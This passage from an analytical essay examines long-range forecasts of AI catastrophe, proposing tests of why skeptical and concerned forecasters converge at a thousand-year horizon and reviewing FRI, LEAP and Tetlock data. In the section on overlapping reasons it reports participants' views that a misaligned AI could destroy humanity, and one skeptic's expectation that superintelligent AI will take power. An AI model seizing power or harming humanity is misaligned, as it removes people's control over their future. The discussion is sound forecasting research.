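Bias is a consistent tendency to go too high or too low. Information is how closely the forecaster's impressions follow what determines the outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation, which is unrelated to the outcomes. The researchers applied the model to forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies and found that training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise.

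Suppose three people each forecast 100 events, of which 30 happen. The first answers 30% every time, so their forecasts contain no bias, noise or information. The second gives high and low answers at random that average 30%, so their forecasts contain noise. The third also averages 30% but gives higher answers for the events that later happen, which requires information. Until the outcomes are known, nobody can tell the second forecaster from the third, or know whether 30% was the right average.

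The thousand-year question has no outcome yet, and even in 3023 it will have only one, the same for all 22 participants, which isn't enough to separate the three parts. The participants' accuracy on short-range questions could help, but nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to forecasts about events centuries away.

We can see some of the noise in these forecasts without knowing the outcomes. FRI asked twice about a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents before 2030. The concerned group's median chance of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long version, where individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Slight differences in wording and respondents may account for part of the change. But if answers to a question about the next seven years were this unstable, the thousand-year medians could easily be ten points apart,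 or equal, by chance.

### How far the reasons overlap

A skeptic's reason for a low estimate this century supports a higher estimate for the next thousand years only if that reason weakens with time. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted most of the written disagreement about the risk by 2100 into four areas: whether AI will advance far enough in time, whether it will have goals that lead it to kill everyone, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and whether people will respond adequately.

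Doubts about the speed of AI progress clearly matter less when the forecast covers a thousand years, and doubts about whether AI could kill everyone may matter less too. On these points, the skeptics could accept much of the concerned group's case but expect the danger later.

The argument about goals doesn't depend on the date, so waiting until 2700 wouldn't settle it. Several skeptics thought that few of an AI's possible goals would require killing everyone. One of them, Gus, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some other skeptics would consider this high. Concerned participants argued that a misaligned AI with almost any goal could destroy humanity, either to remove a threat or as a side effect of using the Earth's resources. It is also unclear whether human responses would get better or worse by 2700.

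One skeptic agreed with the concerned group that vastly superintelligent AI would gain control, writing that "of course it will take power". But this person expected the AI to have at least partly pro-human values, because people would train it on human data and it would descend from earlier AIs that had developed among humans. In most cases, the skeptic would be upset if it did not take power. A concerned participant could agree that AI will be in charge in 2450 and still consider that future a catastrophe.

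The groups' reasons therefore overlap most on how capable AI will become, somewhat on how much power it will eventually have, and much less on what it would do with that power. The breakdown for 2100 also showed that the groups feared mostly different harms. The skeptics' reasons support a higher estimate for the next thousand years than for this century, but they don't explain why that estimate should be 30% rather than 10% or 60%.

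## Tests that separate real agreement from artifact

The possible explanations for the thousand-year agreement make different predictions about questions that FRI didn't ask.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared conditional risk, different timing | If both groups assume the same date for the AI transition, they give similar risks. Totals level off at long horizons. | The groups stay far apart even when they assume the same date. |
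| Arithmetic of accumulation | Totals approach 100% over 10,000 years. | Totals level off far below 100%. |
| Horizon compression | Totals grow too slowly, both for AI and for hazards with known rates. People who see the yearly rates behind their answers raise the later ones. | People judge known hazards correctly and stand by their falling rates for AI. |
| Scale insensitivity | Separate groups give about the same answer for 100 years as for 10,000, or for extinction as for widespread misery. | Answers rise with the horizon and fall when the harm is graver. |
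| Shrinkage | Answers about the distant future gather around a middling number, whatever the hazard, and the number changes with the answer format. | Forecasters give very low figures for rare hazards over long periods, or their answers still follow their theories of AI. |

More than one explanation may be true, so a good test would measure how much each contributes.

### One horizon per person

Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to four groups and ask each group about a different horizon (100, 300, 1,000 or 10,000 years). Collecting everyone's estimate for 2100 some weeks earlier would let the researchers put the same mix of skeptics and concerned participants in each group. The table gives rough estimates of a typical skeptic's answer under each explanation, based on the models from earlier sections.

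| What determines the skeptic's answer | 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single transition with a 40% chance of going badly | 6% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| Constant danger, judged over the full period | 10% | 27% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| Constant danger, with compressed time | 9% | 17% | 28% | 47% |
| No response to the horizon | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A growing pull toward a default of 42% | 9% | 18% | 30% | 41% |

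Asking about 10,000 years would quickly identify forecasters who believe in a constant danger and calculate correctly, while asking about 100 years would identify those who ignore the horizon. Compression would be easier to detect among the concerned participants, who should answer about 97% for 10,000 years if they compress a constant danger and 40% if they expect a single transition.

But a single transition and a pull toward a default would both produce nearly the same answers at every horizon, for both groups. Varying the horizon therefore can't separate the explanation that makes the agreement most meaningful from one that makes it nearly meaningless, and researchers need to ask other questions to do so.

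The test would also need far more than 22 people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 50 has a margin of error of about 10 points. With 200 in each group, the margin falls to about 5 points.

The same experiment could also vary the answer form, giving some people one line for the whole thousand years, some FRI's three periods, and some ten separate centuries. If the total rises with the number of lines, some of the probability comes from how the form divides the time. Researchers should also ask about existential catastrophe and the bad-outcome cluster separately, each by 2100 and by 3023. That would supply the missing figure needed to separate the effect of the longer period from that of the wider definition.

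### Two cases in which only the horizon changed

Some surveys have kept the outcome fixed while lengthening the horizon. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked 34 forecasters, 11 of them experts on nuclear proliferation, how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table gives each group's average answer and the gap calculated from it.

| Horizon | Proliferation experts | Other forecasters | Gap in log-odds |
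|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 1.04 |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 0.57 |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 0.05 |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 0.08 |

This looks much like the AI result, although the subject is different and nobody widened the definition. The 100-year figures are close to the 1,000-year figures of 40% and 30% for AI. Perhaps people are comfortable giving 40% as the probability of a disaster in the distant future.

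The individual answers suggest that forecasters were not drifting toward a shared default. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher chances of nuclear war, and this correlation rose from 0.55 at 10 years to 0.77 at 100. If people had been drifting toward a default, the correlation should have weakened for the distant dates. The two groups' averages met, but individuals still disagreed in line with their theories.

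Some of this pattern may come from the answer scale, which allowed only multiples of 10%. Many people would have had to choose between 0% and 10% for the next decade, which could hide a relationship that was already there. Still, the same check would be useful for AI. If shrinkage is at work, a skeptic's thousand-year answer should have little to do with their views on AI goals or robotics.

Rose Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, reports a follow-up survey that asked participants in the 2022 tournament to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor entirely or to transform the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster then gave human extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the median AI expert gave 6% and 7%. Just extending the horizon by a century cut the gap between the two medians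 from 1.84 to 0.89 in log-odds.

The skeptics' thousand-year estimate for existential catastrophe is missing. If they would have given 3% or more, time is the larger factor in the 2023 agreement. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance by 2200, but they were assuming early AGI, and FRI had not selected them for low estimates, as it later did with the skeptics. Time may therefore account for more than the 30% share it had when the definition changed first.

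### The same transition date for everyone

The most direct way to test whether skeptics and concerned participants share a view of the danger is to give both groups the same date. They could be asked, "Assume that AI displaces humans as the primary force in 2060. What is the chance of each of these six outcomes in the following hundred years?" Other participants, chosen at random, would get 2450 instead. If the two groups disagree only about timing, they should give about the same total probability for the same date.

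The follow-up to the 2022 tournament came close to this design. Among respondents, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. Assuming AGI by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. The superforecasters' figure more than quadrupled, which suggests that the timing of AGI matters a great deal.

However, much of the gap remained. In log-odds, it fell only from 2.20 to 1.84, even though both groups were now assuming the same deadline for AGI. In another version, participants assumed that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The medians were then 1% and 3%, a gap of 1.12 in log-odds. In both versions, the groups still disagreed about what would happen once the AI arrived.

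The increase is also doubtful. The original question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up was about "the probability of human extinction" and did not specify a cause. The superforecasters' tournament median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%, and in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gives 6% for the experts. Participants gave the same figures when they assumed AGI. They may have been answering about AI, as the context suggested, or about any cause, in which case assuming AGI did not change their estimates.

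The questions in a new study should name the cause and refer to displacement rather than AGI, since the 2023 groups already agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. Existential catastrophe should have its own question, because the groups could agree about bad outcomes in general and still disagree about that one.

Answers to such questions need careful interpretation because people imagine different worlds when they accept an assumption. A skeptic told to assume displacement in 2060 has to imagine AI progress they consider very unlikely, and may conclude that their other beliefs about AI were wrong too. A concerned participant told to assume 2450 might infer that people had deliberately slowed AI for centuries. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing how the transition came about, though the added detail would make the scenario less likely.

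### Implied rates and hazards with known frequencies

To test for horizon compression, researchers could convert each person's answers into yearly rates, show the person those rates and let them revise their answers. Someone who gave the skeptics' median answers would see the yearly rate drop sharply after 2200. If they had overlooked how long that last period is, they would probably raise their estimate for it. If they expected AI to become safer, they would leave the estimate unchanged and could explain why.

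Inviting people to revise may itself change their answers, so a comparison group should get the invitation without the rates. The instructions should also say that the yearly risk can reasonably rise or fall over time. Otherwise, participants may take the table of rates as a hint that the rates should be equal.

Natural hazards provide a control because scientists can estimate their frequency from physical evidence. Asteroid and comet impacts and supervolcanoes are good candidates, and both appear alongside AI in RAND's (2024) assessment of catastrophic risk. Suppose participants learn that eruptions of a certain size occur once every 10,000 years on average. The chance of at least one is 0.8% over 77 years and 9.5% over a thousand. Someone who compresses time as in the table above would say about 3% for the thousand years, while someone drawn toward a middling default would say well over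 9.5%. The control can therefore distinguish two errors that look alike in the AI answers.

The 2022 tournament contains a short-range version of this control. Superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from causes that humans don't produce, and their medians were 0.0004% by 2030, 0.0014% by 2050 and 0.0043% by 2100. Those dates were about 8, 28 and 78 years away, so all three medians imply nearly the same yearly rate, about one in two million. For extinction caused by AI, the same forecasters' median for 2100 was 3,800 times their median for 2030.

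Superforecasters evidently don't compress time or ignore the horizon over several decades, at least when they can compare their answers for several dates. They also don't apply one standard curve to every danger. But 78 years is still within a human lifetime, and these errors may appear only over longer periods.

Paying participants for accuracy is difficult in any of these tests because nobody can wait for the outcome. For dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting others' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better at this because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small social group. A test for real agreement should probably avoid rewarding people for predicting each other's answers.

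### Whether risk estimates have followed timelines

AI's rapid progress since 2023 provides something close to a natural test of whether the skeptics saw less danger this century mainly because they expected AI to take over later. If that was the main reason, those who now expect it sooner should be more worried about this century. The increase should be large. In the transition model, moving the skeptics' median date for displacement from 2450 to 2150 would raise their probability of a bad outcome by 2100 from about 5% to 14%.

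Skeptical forecasters have had good reason to shorten their timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds from the 2022 tournament's resolved questions that participants underestimated AI, the superforecasters most of all. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while domain experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad result, which AI achieved in July 2025 by reaching the gold-medal standard.

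The experts made larger errors on other questions, which helps explain why the groups were about equally accurate overall. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. More importantly for the dispute over AI, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Accuracy about the early 2020s therefore doesn't yet give us a reason to trust either the worried or the unworried more about 2100.

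More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor.

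The AGI question doesn't show how far anyone's timeline moved, because FRI had not asked the panel that question before. But FRI did ask the panel twice, nine months apart, how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by about half.

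Even these forecasts may have been too cautious. Panelists predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The AGI question is also hard to interpret because respondents had to say when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so an answer combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the writer titotal criticized an earlier LEAP question for the same reason and recommended that FRI also ask directly how likely the progress is. FRI corrected its description of that question but maintained that its main findings stood.

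Weeks after the AGI survey, the panel forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts under slow and under rapid AI progress up to 2030. The 2022 tournament included a question about a catastrophe of the same size.

| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
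|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures don't show experts' risk estimates rising as timelines shortened. Even assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts put the risk by 2100 slightly below the 2022 median. But the 2022 median comes from only 30 AI experts in a tournament about existential risk, while LEAP also includes economists, policy researchers and people from industry. If the LEAP group was less worried to begin with, that could hide a real increase.

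The report doesn't give superforecasters' medians for this catastrophe, which would be the most useful ones for judging the skeptics. Superforecasters put the chance of a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 70% by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. About 70% of superforecasters also expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. They take some dangers seriously, but neither answer shows whether they have become more worried about catastrophe.

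The contrast between slow and rapid progress is better evidence about timing, because the same people gave estimates for both scenarios. The experts' estimates were about 12 times as high under rapid progress for 2030, and 5 times as high for both 2050 and 2100. If slow progress only postponed the danger, the estimates for the slow scenario should start to catch up after 2050, the experts' median year for AGI. Instead, they rise by one percentage point between 2050 and 2100, while those for the rapid scenario rise by five.

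Panelists explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. On this view, a later transition is safer. In the simple timing model, an AI takeover is equally dangerous whenever it comes. But if the 2023 participants thought as these experts do, a skeptic expecting displacement in 2450 should have given it a better chance of going well than someone expecting it in 2045. A disagreement about timing alone would then not produce equal long-run totals. Some experts may also have taken slow progress as a sign that AGI won't arrive this century at all, which would keep the later figures low for another reason.

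Larger surveys don't settle the matter either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that timelines have shortened across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the date for full automation of occupations moved 48 years earlier, but the median estimates of extinction risk didn't change. The timing explanation predicts this, because the extinction questions had no deadline and an earlier transition changes only when the danger comes. But the medians would also stay the same if respondents gave the same familiar numbers without thinking about timing.

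LEAP could provide a much better test because it follows the same people over time. FRI would need to ask each panelist, on two occasions, when they expect displacement and how likely they think catastrophe is by 2100 and by 3023. If timing is what matters, people who move their dates earlier should raise their estimates for 2100 and leave those for 3023 almost unchanged.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

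None of these tests would show whether 30% or 40% is accurate. The best evidence on long-range accuracy comes from the other forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1988 and 1997. Each round covered 21 possible new nuclear powers, and the second added 40 questions about borders and secession. The forecasters answered for about one country a minute.

By 2022, the researchers could score everything except the nuclear-war forecasts for 50 and 100 years. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

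| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Experts in the subject | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Secession and border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The proliferation experts also beat a formula, even though it was given the number of candidates that would go nuclear in each period. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't simply giving every country a high chance. Errors on the border questions grew about two and a half times as fast as the horizon lengthened.

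So people can sometimes make useful forecasts 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, where a well-informed person could name the likely candidates. Nobody in 1997 needed to imagine a new kind of weapon or a world without nation-states. When the researchers extended the trend in accuracy, the border forecasts became no better than coin tosses just after 50 years. They projected that the proliferation experts would still beat coin tosses after a century, but a thousand years is 40 times as long as the 25 years they observed.

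The experts' better score on nuclear war also depended on one outcome. They gave war a lower chance than the less expert group did, and it didn't happen. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their Brier score for it would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the less expert group. That one event would have reversed the ranking, and the thousand-year AI question also concerns a single event.

Long-range forecasts can become impossible to score. Open Philanthropy notes that a quantity measured reliably when a forecast is made may not be later. Two of FRI's six outcomes depend on survey scores for well-being, so scoring them in 3023 would require someone to keep asking people comparable questions for a thousand years.
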